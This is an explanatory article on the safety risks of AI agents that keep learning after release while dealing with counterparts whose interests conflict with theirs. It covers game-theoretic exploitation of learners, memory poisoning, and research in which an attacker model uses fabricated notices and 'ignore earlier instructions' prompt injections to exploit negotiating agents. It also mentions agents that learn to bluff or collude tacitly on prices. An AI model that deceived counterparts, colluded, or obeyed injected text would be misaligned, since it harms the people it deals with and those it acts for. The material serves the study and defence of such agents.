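# Safety risks of AI agents that keep learning after release while dealing with parties whose interests conflict with theirs

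## What does it mean for an agent to keep learning after release, and who is on the other side?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, placing bids or buying goods. Some agents follow a rule that stays fixed after release. Others keep changing their rule based on experience, some of which comes from dealing with people and programs whose goals conflict with the agent's.

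A small manufacturer might use an AI agent to buy cardboard boxes. Every Monday the agent haggles by email with the same four suppliers. In its first month, it opens each exchange with an offer ten percent below last week's price. Two suppliers lower their prices and two stop replying, so the agent keeps opening low with the first pair and starts nearer the market price with the others. By summer, it negotiates in a way that nobody at the manufacturer specified or tested. The suppliers have also had months to study the agent, and one may have noticed that it raises its offer whenever a reply takes more than a day.

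An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and its learning rule is the procedure that changes the policy in response to experience. A learning agent, or learner, is one whose policy changes after release because of its interactions. A frozen agent keeps the policy it had at release, though it can still react to what it observes. The counterpart is the person, firm or agent on the other side of the interaction, which here is each supplier.

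### What can change after release

*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2025) surveys how developers adapt agents built on large language models through further training, memory and skills.

Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the neural network that determine its output. A developer collects records of the agent's interactions, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. One common technique, low-rank adaptation, trains less than one percent as many weights as full retraining and typically matches its quality. Changes to the weights reach everyone who receives the new version, so one customer's dealings can alter how the agent treats another. The model may also lose older abilities as it acquires new ones.

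With memory, the weights stay the same, and the agent stores notes or records that it looks up later. The purchasing agent might save a note that one supplier accepts four percent below list price at the end of the month. The next time that supplier writes, the agent retrieves the note and uses it to bargain.

Skills are reusable procedures, and an agent's own instructions are similar. An agent that adds "never accept a first offer" to its standing instructions will start every later negotiation with that rule. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) notes that some systems go further and rewrite their own prompts or code, keeping the changes that raise an externally supplied score. An agent that only follows a skill written by a user is not learning from it. OpenAI presents skills in ChatGPT as a way to turn repeatable tasks into structured workflows, and whether such a skill counts as learning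 depends on whether the agent or the user edits it.

An agent may also keep a model of its counterpart, meaning an estimate of what the other side wants, knows or will do next. Suppose the purchasing agent starts with even odds that a new supplier is soft or firm. Soft suppliers cut their price in any given exchange 80 percent of the time, and firm ones 20 percent of the time. After one price cut, the estimated chance that the supplier is soft rises from 50 to 80 percent, and after a second it reaches about 94 percent. The estimate can be stored in the weights, in a memory file or in a separate program. It differs from other things the agent learns because it describes the other party, who controls much of the evidence. A firm supplier can therefore pass for a soft one by making two small price cuts.

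An agent learns when something from one dealing carries over into later ones. An agent that changes its tone halfway through a conversation because the supplier has become annoyed is only reacting, which a frozen agent does too. Jiang and colleagues draw a similar line within memory, between a short-term store that holds the context of the current task and a long-term store that persists across sessions. A simple test for learning is to send the agent the same message, in the same circumstances, in March and again in June. If the answers differ because of what happened in between, and not by chance, the agent has learned.

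Jiang and colleagues call a system "frozen" if its core model does not change, even when its memory grows. The term makes sense for engineers deciding what to train, but it is misleading for safety. A system with fixed weights and a growing memory is still a learning agent, and it can behave in June in ways no one saw in March.

### Which deployed systems learn, and from whom

The clearest documented cases of changing weights come from Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or reject. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains the model on those responses using reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded actions more frequent. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75,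 a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to suggest an edit only when the chance of acceptance exceeds one in four.

The method needs responses to the current version of the model, since responses to an older version reflect a policy that has since changed. Cursor therefore repeatedly released a new version, collected responses and trained again, with each cycle taking one and a half to two hours. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day at the time. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher.

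Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop that turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) of user interaction into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and then releases it. A new version could go out as often as every five hours. They use live users because they find a person much harder to simulate than a computer. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. The account dates from March 2026, and whether the loop still ran in the same form late that year is unconfirmed.

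Jackson and colleagues called their approach to Tab unusual. They wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers, then released a new model every few months. GitHub has shipped several major updates to the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit. A series of releases amounts to learning from counterparts when users' responses to one version shape the next. Releasing new versions is not enough by itself, because each version can be a frozen agent that its developers trained on data they chose.

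Programmers and their coding assistants want much the same thing, so these assistants learn with little conflict of interest. Personal agents also deal with outsiders. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the Muse agent can negotiate on a person's behalf, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. In both cases, the other party would prefer a different price. Muse also remembers what matters to its user and learns from their conversations. It asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and users can tell it to forget things it has learned.

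Meta's announcement suggests that experience can persist in two ways. It can be kept in the memory of a single user's agent, or it can be used to train Meta's models. Users can opt out of this training, which implies that some users' interactions may be used for it. Meta does not say whether Muse also learns from the other side of a deal, for example by changing its bargaining tactics after a car buyer walks away.

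OpenAI's dots are a similar product. They run on the GPT-6 Astra model and learn continuously from feedback, according to the Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists tasks such as looking for a better internet deal and, once the user approves, starting a refund request with a shop. Learning from feedback could mean new weights, new memories or both, but only memory is documented. *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how its user likes to work.

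According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. An inbox contains messages from shops, landlords and strangers, so the memory may be formed partly from text that a counterpart wrote. ChatGPT also updates its memory without being asked. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a feature called Dreaming, which synthesizes information from conversations in the background and revises old entries. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went.

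Advertising, retail pricing and financial trading have long used automated decisions, but not all the algorithms involved learn. Hartline (2026) writes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads all use algorithms, and that many of these marketplaces offer algorithms to their participants as products. A pricing program that always undercuts the cheapest rival by one cent does not learn, even if its prices change every hour, whereas one that tries several margins and shifts towards those that earned most does. Similarly, an ad-bidding program may apply a fixed formula to each bid or revise the formula based on past auctions, and a trading program may always split a large order into equal pieces or change the split after seeing how the market moved on earlier days. An outsider who sees only the prices, bids or orders may have trouble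 telling whether the program learns.

### Conflict, commitment and equilibrium

In game theory, an interaction is zero-sum if one side's gain is the other's equal loss. For example, once the manufacturer and a supplier have settled on a thousand boxes, every dollar off the price is a dollar the manufacturer gains and the supplier loses. Most commerce is mixed-motive, meaning that the two sides' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Both firms prefer some deal to no deal, but they disagree about the price.

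A small invented game shows the other basic ideas. The price is already settled. Each week the supplier decides whether to ship good boxes or cheap ones, and the purchasing agent decides how many to order without being able to inspect them first. Each cell lists the supplier's payoff, then the buyer's.

| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Good boxes | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Cheap boxes | 5, 0 | 2, 1 |

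A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other side does. If the supplier provides cheap boxes, the buyer's best response is a small order, which gives it a payoff of 1, compared with 0 for a large order. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each side's action is a best response to the other's. The only one in this game is cheap boxes and a small order, with payoffs of 2 for the supplier and 1 for the buyer. Both firms would do better with good boxes and a large order, but the supplier would then gain by quietly switching to cheap boxes.

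The outcome changes if the supplier can commit to a strategy in advance. If it binds itself to ship good boxes every week, and the buyer knows this, the buyer places large orders and the supplier earns 4. The supplier can earn more by committing to a random mix. If it ships good boxes one week in three, a large order earns the buyer 1 on average, the same as a small one, so a slightly higher share of good boxes makes large orders the buyer's better choice. The supplier then earns almost 4.67. That figure is its Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy first and letting the other side choose its best response. The buyer gets little more than it had at the Nash equilibrium.

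This works even if the buyer never hears about the commitment. Hartline points out that any reasonable learning algorithm will learn to best respond to a leader who keeps to one strategy. The purchasing agent could discover from its own records that large orders pay slightly more, and act on that.

Exploitability measures how much a policy loses, on average, to the opponent best suited to beat it. If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. With one point at stake per round, the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of zero.

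### Regret, and one learning rule in full

Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game in a reasonable amount of time. An agent therefore can't always calculate an equilibrium and play it, so researchers often judge learners by a less demanding standard.

Regret is how much more a learner would have earned by playing its best single action throughout. If B is the total that the best single action would have earned over n rounds, and E is what the learner did earn, then regret per round is (B − E)/n. If a buyer saved $400 over ten weeks but would have saved $520 by opening with a low offer every week, its regret is $12 a week. A rule has vanishing regret, or is "no-regret", if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the rounds accumulate, whatever the sequence of payoffs. Swap regret is a stricter measure that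 allows a separate replacement for each action the learner used.

The obvious learning rule, "follow the leader", fails this standard. It always picks the action with the best record so far, so an adversary that controls the payoffs can predict each choice, give it a payoff of 0 and give every other action a payoff of 1. After n rounds the learner has earned nothing, but at least one action went unused in at least half the rounds and would have earned at least n/2. Regret is therefore at least one half per round, however many rounds are played. Hartline's proof applies to every rule that picks its action without randomness.

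Multiplicative weights, also known as exponential weights or Hedge, fixes the fault by choosing at random and favouring actions with better records. It gives action i the weight exp(η × U(i)), where U(i) is the total payoff that action i would have earned so far and η, the step size, sets how strongly the record counts. The agent then chooses each action with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Hartline writes the weight as (1 + ε) raised to the power U(i)/h, where h is the largest possible payoff in a round. This is the same rule with η = ln(1 + ε)/h.

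Suppose the purchasing agent has three tactics and a step size of 0.5. Payoffs range from 0 to 1, and after each week the agent can tell what each tactic would have earned.

| Tactic | Chance, week 1 | Payoff, week 1 | Chance, week 2 | Payoff, week 2 | Chance, week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open low | 0.333 | 1.0 | 0.426 | 0.0 | 0.342 |
| Open near market price | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.316 | 0.8 | 0.378 |
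| Ask for a bulk discount | 0.333 | 0.0 | 0.258 | 0.6 | 0.280 |

In week 1 no tactic has a record, so every weight is exp(0) = 1 and each tactic has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Opening low turns out best, so its weight becomes exp(0.5 × 1.0) = 1.649, while the other two become exp(0.5 × 0.4) = 1.221 and exp(0) = 1. The weights sum to 3.870, so the chance of opening low in week 2 is 1.649/3.870, or 0.426.

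That week the suppliers stand firm and opening low earns nothing. The totals are now 1.0, 1.2 and 0.6, and the weights are 1.649, 1.822 and 1.350, so opening near the market price has the largest weight for week 3. The agent's expected total over the two weeks is 0.874, compared with 1.2 for the best single tactic, which is a regret of 0.163 per week.

A larger step size helps the learner find good actions faster but makes it easier for adversarial noise to throw off. Hartline shows that, with the step size tuned to the number of rounds n, expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k / n) for k actions and payoffs between 0 and h. For three tactics and payoffs between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.29 after a year of weekly haggling and 0.07 after a thousand rounds. The purchasing agent would need nineteen years to play a thousand rounds, but software that takes part in frequent auctions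 could do so far sooner.

The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the payoffs, but it is weaker than it seems because the model behind it is what Hartline calls stateless: an action affects the payoff in its own round and nothing later. Suppliers, however, can react in later rounds. Had the agent opened low every week, they might have raised their list prices, and the $520 in the earlier example would never have been on offer. Regret leaves out such reactions because it compares the learner's results with what it would have earned if the counterpart's moves had stayed the same. An agent can therefore have almost no regret and still have done badly, because the other side chose the moves it learned from.

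### Four dangers

An optimizer is a counterpart that knows or infers the agent's learning rule and plans its moves around it. It can steer the agent, which means influencing what the agent learns through ordinary, permitted moves. For example, a supplier might delay every reply because the agent has learned to offer more after delays. Poisoning means corrupting the data, feedback or memory from which the agent learns, as when a supplier plants a false record in a file that the agent will consult for months.

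Harm can also arise without manipulation, when a harmful strategy benefits the agent. An agent that gains from a bluff may learn to bluff again, and rival pricing agents may learn to keep prices high without an agreement, which is known as tacit collusion.

When the other party also learns, the two sides' behaviour becomes harder to predict. Each side's changes alter what the other learns from, so their joint behaviour may settle into a pattern that neither developer foresaw, or may not settle at all.

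Finally, tests go out of date. If a developer tests the purchasing agent in January and it keeps learning, the suppliers will be dealing with a different policy by June.

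## Would it be safer to freeze the agent before release?

Freezing the agent would remove much of these risks. Test results from January would still apply to the policy in June. Because the agent would no longer be learning, suppliers could not steer or poison its learning, and it could not pick up a habit of bluffing. When something went wrong, the developer could replay the incident against exactly the same policy.

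A frozen agent can no longer correct its own mistakes. If the manufacturer had frozen its purchasing agent on the first Monday, the agent would still be opening ten percent below last week's price with the two suppliers who stopped replying. The supplier who noticed that slow replies bring higher offers could keep replying slowly for as long as the agent stayed in service. A learning agent might find that it was paying this supplier more than the others and stop doing so.

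Language models have habits that a counterpart can exploit in this way. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that negotiating agents accurately inferred what the other side valued but did not reliably use that knowledge to get better terms. Opening offers largely determined the final agreements. A counterpart that knows this can open every negotiation with an extreme demand.

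### An opponent that learns only from its profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, measured how much a counterpart can gain by studying a fixed agent. They set an attacker running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 against six target agents, each built on a different language model. The attacker's prompt, its written instructions for negotiating, could change between trials, while the target's stayed fixed.

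The search begins with a plain prompt that describes the game and tells the attacker to maximize its payoff. In each round, the program writes three variants of every prompt in its pool, plays each variant against the target several times and averages the attacker's profit. It keeps the four most profitable variants. After five rounds and at most about sixty prompts, it returns the best one. Nobody checks the transcripts for deceptive messages, so the program selects prompts only by profit.

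The researchers used four games of at most ten turns each, in which players can send messages as well as make moves. In ultimatum bargaining, two players divide 100 points. Each has a private cost of 30, so a deal leaves 40 points to share, and both get zero if they fail to agree. In the auction, each player makes one secret bid for an item worth 30 to both, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. In the trading game, a buyer who values a good at 80 haggles with a seller whose cost is 40. In the public-goods game, each player gains 70 if their combined contributions reach 100, and otherwise both get their money back.

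The results for ultimatum bargaining are averages over twenty test episodes. The last column shows how the target did after a repair described below.

| Target model | Attacker's surplus before search | Attacker's surplus after search | Target's surplus after search | Target's surplus after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
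| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, the players split the surplus almost evenly. Afterwards, the attacker's average against five of the six targets was more than the whole surplus. A figure of 65 means that the attacker took 95 of the 100 points and kept 65 after subtracting its cost. The target got the other 5 points and lost 25 after subtracting its cost of 30, though it could have refused and lost nothing. GPT-OSS-120B's results show no variation, so it accepted the same losing split in all twenty episodes.

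GPT-5.2 was less robust than it looks. Its average and the attacker's add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that about seven of the twenty episodes ended without a deal. It lost about 20 points in each of the other thirteen.

The attacker also gained against every target in the other three games. GPT-OSS-120B, playing the seller in the trading game, sold for about 20 on average when its cost was 40. In the public-goods game, it paid the full 100 for a project worth 70 to it, while the attacker paid nothing.

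Some of the winning messages were ordinary hard bargaining, such as a low first offer with a claim that another supplier would match it. Others were fabrications. In one, the attacker told the target that a display fault had swapped the two players' shares, so that a 95–5 split in the attacker's favour actually favoured the target. Another was a fake official notice that the auction would treat any bid above 3 as zero. Wang, Politi and colleagues emphasize that the attacker relied mainly on negotiation tactics and not on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. However, in several of their published examples the attacker tells the target to ignore its earlier instructions, so the results reflect both bargaining and prompt injection, the planting of commands in text that an agent reads.

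### Repairing the target with written rules

The same team used the failures to build a defence. From three of the games, they selected the episodes in which the target ended with a loss, and from the auction, those in which the attacker gained at least 25. They had the target model summarize its recurring mistakes in a short list of notes, then added the notes to the top of its prompt without changing its weights.

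The notes stopped the heavy losses in ultimatum bargaining, and all six targets now made a profit against the same attacker. The bargains were still uneven, however, with the targets averaging between about 2 and 9 points, compared with about 20 before the search.

The evidence for the repair is also narrow. Each average comes from twenty episodes of a simple game with clear payoffs, and one model played every attacker. In the main test, the attacker could not search again after the target changed. In preliminary tests that let it search again, the results held up in most settings, but a minority of cases needed more rounds of attack and repair.

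If a company kept adding such notes after release in response to real counterparts, its frozen agent would become a learning one. But the company could at least read each lesson before the agent used it.

### How amateurs' tricks beat superhuman Go programs

Stronger play does not by itself remove such weaknesses. The best-known demonstration comes from the board game Go, which programs play far better than humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, by training an opponent against a frozen copy of it. The opponent could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights.

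Their first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it. The researchers then trained a new opponent against the patched program, and it exposed a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often rated its chance of winning above 99 percent until one move before the capture.

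This opponent won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It was otherwise a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and building territory.

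KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attack soon stopped working, but after further training the attacker won 47 percent of games against the updated program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- Training on hand-made examples of the attack cut the original attacker's win rate to zero. Retraining the attacker raised it to 92 percent, at 8 percent of the computing cost of the defence.
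- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a program that beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A newly trained attacker still won 81 percent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096.
- Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, left a program that lost 78 percent of games to a retrained attacker.

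These defences made attacks harder but did not end them. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues later combined the two network types, which cut the known attack's estimated success rate from 70 to 24 percent. That estimate comes from 24 existing game records, so it doesn't show how the design would fare against an attacker trained to beat it. In a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator said that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. He still called the underlying research problem unsolved, because some rare arrangement of stones can always lead the network to a wrong judgment.

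The Go experiments support learning after release in one respect. Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack takes much more computing to find than to defend against, 18 times as much in their alternating rounds of attack and defence. They suggested, but did not test, a defender that updates alongside its attackers. A frozen defender gives up this advantage because attackers can keep searching for new attacks and it cannot adapt. The same problem affects language-model agents. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection, the attack program reruns its search against whatever defence a developer has installed.

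### Frozen agents that resist exploitation

A fixed policy isn't necessarily easy to exploit. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can't beat a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability, on average, however long they study that player. In mixed-motive games, a fixed policy that responds to the other side's actions can even improve the other side's behaviour.

The box supplier from the earlier example shows how. Suppose the purchasing agent places a large order if last week's boxes were good and a small one if they were cheap. A supplier that always ships good boxes earns 4 a week. If it ships cheap boxes once, it earns 5 that week but only 1 the next, when it must fill a small order with good boxes to get large orders again. That averages 3 a week over the two weeks. If it keeps shipping cheap boxes, its income falls to 2 a week. The supplier therefore earns the most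 by shipping good boxes, except perhaps in the last week of the contract, and the agent doesn't need to learn anything.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained agents to behave in roughly this way. Their method adjusts the usual reinforcement learning so that it favours actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the other player when it has done worse. They then froze the agent and let a selfish opponent learn against it. The opponent failed to exploit it, although a similar opponent learned to exploit a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, which cooperated too readily.

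Developers can therefore do much of the learning before release. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer agent that kept making a profit against sellers who begged or insulted it, including in a setting where GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing. However, those sellers followed fixed instructions and did not search for the buyer's weaknesses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a harder test, in which researchers trained an attacker and a defender together and then ran established jailbreak searches against the defender. The success rate of one search fell from 45 to about 7 percent, and that of another from 62 to 25 percent, so a persistent attacker could still succeed even at the lower rate.

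### Solving a frozen agent, leading a learning one

Freezing an agent before release prevents counterparts from steering what it learns through the experience they give it, but it also means that they can search for a weakness and exploit it indefinitely. None of these experiments tested the same agent both frozen and learning against the same adaptive opponent, so any judgment about which risk is greater must rest partly on reasoning. The answer depends on the number of rounds, the stakes in each round and how well the counterpart can observe the agent.

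Searching for the prompt that works best against a frozen agent becomes worthwhile when the attacker can use it many times. Suppose the attacker in the ultimatum game tries each of its sixty prompts five times and earns nothing from those 300 deals. At its usual 20.5 points per deal, it would give up 6,150 points. Against GPT-OSS-120B, it would then gain an extra 44.5 points per deal and make up the loss within 139 deals. A supplier who haggles once a week would need almost six years to complete the search. But if thousands of companies use the same frozen agent, an attacker can spread the search across all of them and use the result against each.

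A counterpart's influence on a learning agent depends more on its share of the agent's experience than on the total amount of experience. A supplier involved in one in ten thousand of the dealings an agent learns from will usually have little influence on its general policy. Any one of the manufacturer's four suppliers has far more. If the agent keeps separate notes on each supplier, each controls most of the evidence about itself, however many others there are.

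An agent that keeps learning is safer than a frozen one when each deal is small, because it can afford the losses it learns from. Suppose a trick costs the agent $5 a deal, and a learner needs twenty bad deals to recognise it. Over ten thousand such deals, the learner loses $100, while a frozen agent loses $50,000 unless someone steps in. On a single contract worth a million dollars, the learner would discover the trick only after the loss. A supplier could also gain the learner's trust by dealing honestly on twenty small orders, then cheat on the large one. A frozen agent that demands the same guarantees on every large order would still demand them, however good the supplier's record.

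A frozen agent is most vulnerable when counterparts can practise on a copy, as the Go researchers did. Anyone can download a model with public weights or subscribe to many commercial agents, so an attacker may find a weakness before its first real deal with the agent. Practising on an old copy of a learning agent is less useful, since the deployed version may have changed. The attacker must infer what the agent has learned since, which is hard if the attacker sees only its own dealings with the agent and much easier if the agent's prices or bids are public.

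As a middle option, developers can release a series of frozen versions and check each update before it takes effect. If a new version comes out every three months, a counterpart who finds a trick that works on the agent can use it for up to three months. Cursor's five-hour cycle would shorten that to hours, but developers would also have only hours to find out whether a counterpart had shaped the update.

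## Can the other side steer what the agent learns?

The other side can steer an agent by choosing moves based on what the agent will learn from them. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, described one version as the problem of getting taught and exploited. A player plays badly on purpose, waits for the learner to adapt, and then profits from the adaptation.

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) compares a player who misleads a learning opponent to a pool shark, who deliberately loses low-stakes games and then beats the same opponent for more money. A shark who loses five games at $10 each and then wins one at $200 spends $50 on the false lesson and gets back $200. Every shot is real and within the rules, but the opponent wrongly treats past play as a fair sample of future play.

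Many learning rules have the same flaw. Ahmadi and colleagues study learners whose next move depends only on how often the counterpart has used each action. They call the counterpart's strategy non-deceptive if the counterpart could announce it in advance and keep to it, even if it involves choosing at random. The most the counterpart can earn with such a strategy is the Stackelberg value, and anything more it can earn by changing its play over time is its deception bonus.

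Some games offer no bonus for misleading the learner. If one of the learner's actions is best whatever the counterpart does, the learner will keep choosing it regardless of what the counterpart tries to teach it. In other games the bonus can be as large as the payoffs allow. Programs that study an opponent's habits in order to exploit them face the same danger. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing methods are often vulnerable to deceptive adversaries. This is one reason to cap what a program may lose by acting on its beliefs about an opponent.

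### A worked example over 1,000 rounds

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) describes a small game in which an optimizer gains a lot by changing its play once. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff, then the learner's. The 0.1 replaces a small positive number in the original.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

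The optimizer prefers the outcome where it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, which gives it a payoff of 2. But the learner's best response to Bottom is Mid, which gives the optimizer −2.

Suppose first that the optimizer commits to playing Bottom with probability q and Top otherwise. The learner's average payoffs are then:

- Left: 0.1(1 − q) − q = 0.1 − 1.1q
- Mid: −(1 − q) + q = 2q − 1
- Right: 0

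The learner's best response is Left when q is below 1/11, Right when q is between 1/11 and 1/2, and Mid when q is above 1/2. The optimizer earns 0 against Left and −2 against Mid. Against Right it earns 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2, which rises to 0 when q reaches 1/2. The most it can earn by committing, its Stackelberg value, is therefore 0.

Suppose the learner uses the follow-the-leader rule, choosing whichever action would have earned the most against all the optimizer's past moves. It starts with Left and switches when another action would have earned as much as its current one. The optimizer plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times.

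| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Running totals at the end: Left, Mid, Right | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 | 0 |

During the first 500 rounds, Left gains 0.1 a round and reaches a total of 50, while Mid falls to −500. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round, so its lead over Right lasts another 50 rounds. The learner then moves to Right. Mid is now the best action by one point per round, but its total is still −450. It needs 450 more rounds to catch up with Right, and the optimizer collects 2 in each of them. The game ends just as Mid catches up. If the optimizer kept playing Bottom, the learner would switch to Mid and the optimizer would start losing 2 a round.

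The optimizer has earned 900, or 0.9 a round, against a Stackelberg value of 0.

The learner's regret is zero, so it can't be used to detect that anything went wrong. The learner earned 50 − 50 + 0 = 0 in total. Playing Left throughout would have earned 50 − 500 = −450, Mid −500 + 500 = 0, and Right 0, so no single action would have done better.

The learner's swap regret, which is calculated separately for each action it played, is 450, or 0.45 a round. In the 550 rounds in which the learner played Left, it earned 0. Right would also have earned 0, and Mid would have earned −500 + 50 = −450, so switching to either would not have helped. In the 450 rounds in which it played Right, it earned 0, while Mid would have earned 450. Ordinary regret doesn't reflect this missed gain because it is calculated over the whole game, and Mid's losses in the first half cancel its gains in the second.

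Follow the leader is a crude rule, but more careful rules have the same weakness. Multiplicative weights shifts its probabilities gradually, so the optimizer gives up more during the first phase and gains less during the second. With a step size of 0.05, the same sequence of moves still earns the optimizer an average of about 0.59 a round, and this average approaches 0.9 as the game gets longer because the shifts take up a smaller share of the rounds.

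Deng and colleagues prove the general result for rules they call mean-based, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly lower than the best action's. Multiplicative weights, follow the perturbed leader and EXP3 are all standard rules of this kind. The same moves work against all of them, so the optimizer doesn't need to know which one it faces.

### How much each kind of learner concedes

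An optimizer can get almost its Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner, as long as each of the learner's actions is sometimes strictly better than all its others. In Deng and colleagues' proof, the optimizer plays the best mix of actions it could commit to in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is the learner's only best response. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose other responses in only a vanishing share of rounds before it builds up too much regret.

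In zero-sum games, the optimizer can't get more than the Stackelberg value from a no-regret learner. Over the whole game, the learner earns nearly as much as it would have by always playing the best single reply to the optimizer's average mix of moves. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, the optimizer is left with about what that mix would earn against its best reply, and the Stackelberg value is the most any mix can earn that way. An optimizer that teaches the learner a false lesson therefore loses at least as much in doing so as it gains later.

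A learner with only two actions is also exempt. Its choices can be replaced by always using the first action, always using the second, or exchanging the two. The regret for exchanging them is the sum of the regrets for the other two replacements, so if those vanish, the swap regret does too. Against a learner with vanishing swap regret, the other side can get no more than the Stackelberg value in any two-player game of this kind.

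The earlier box supplier example shows that this exemption may protect the buyer very little. Suppose the buyer, which has only two actions, starts with a large order and follows the leader from then on, while the supplier ships good boxes for 100 weeks and cheap ones for the next 200. In the buyer's records, each good week increases the lead of large orders over small ones by two points, and each cheap week reduces it by one. The buyer therefore places large orders for all 300 weeks. The supplier earns (100 × 4 + 200 × 5)/300, or 4.67 a week, which is its Stackelberg value. It would earn the same by shipping good boxes at random a third of the time from the start. However, the buyer averages only 1 a week, compared with 3 if the supplier had always shipped good boxes.

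The zero-sum exemption applies only to learning rules whose regret vanishes, which excludes follow the leader. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example that is zero-sum except for a negligible reward. The learner wins 1 if it matches the optimizer's choice between two actions and loses 1 if it doesn't. It can also stay out, which gives the optimizer nothing and the learner the tiny reward. No announced strategy earns the optimizer more than 0. But if the optimizer alternates its two actions, the learner stays out whenever the optimizer has played both equally often. Once one action is ahead, the learner tries to match it just as the optimizer switches to the other, so the optimizer wins every second round.

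Randomised rules can also be exploited. *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies zero-sum games in which the learner uses a constant step size and a rule from a family that includes multiplicative weights. It proves that an optimizer's total gain is at least of the order of N/η, where N is the number of the learner's suboptimal actions and η is the step size. Over a long game this gain is negligible per round, so it doesn't contradict the exemption. It could still be a noticeable loss for an agent that takes small steps and plays only a few hundred rounds.

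### A defence based on separate records

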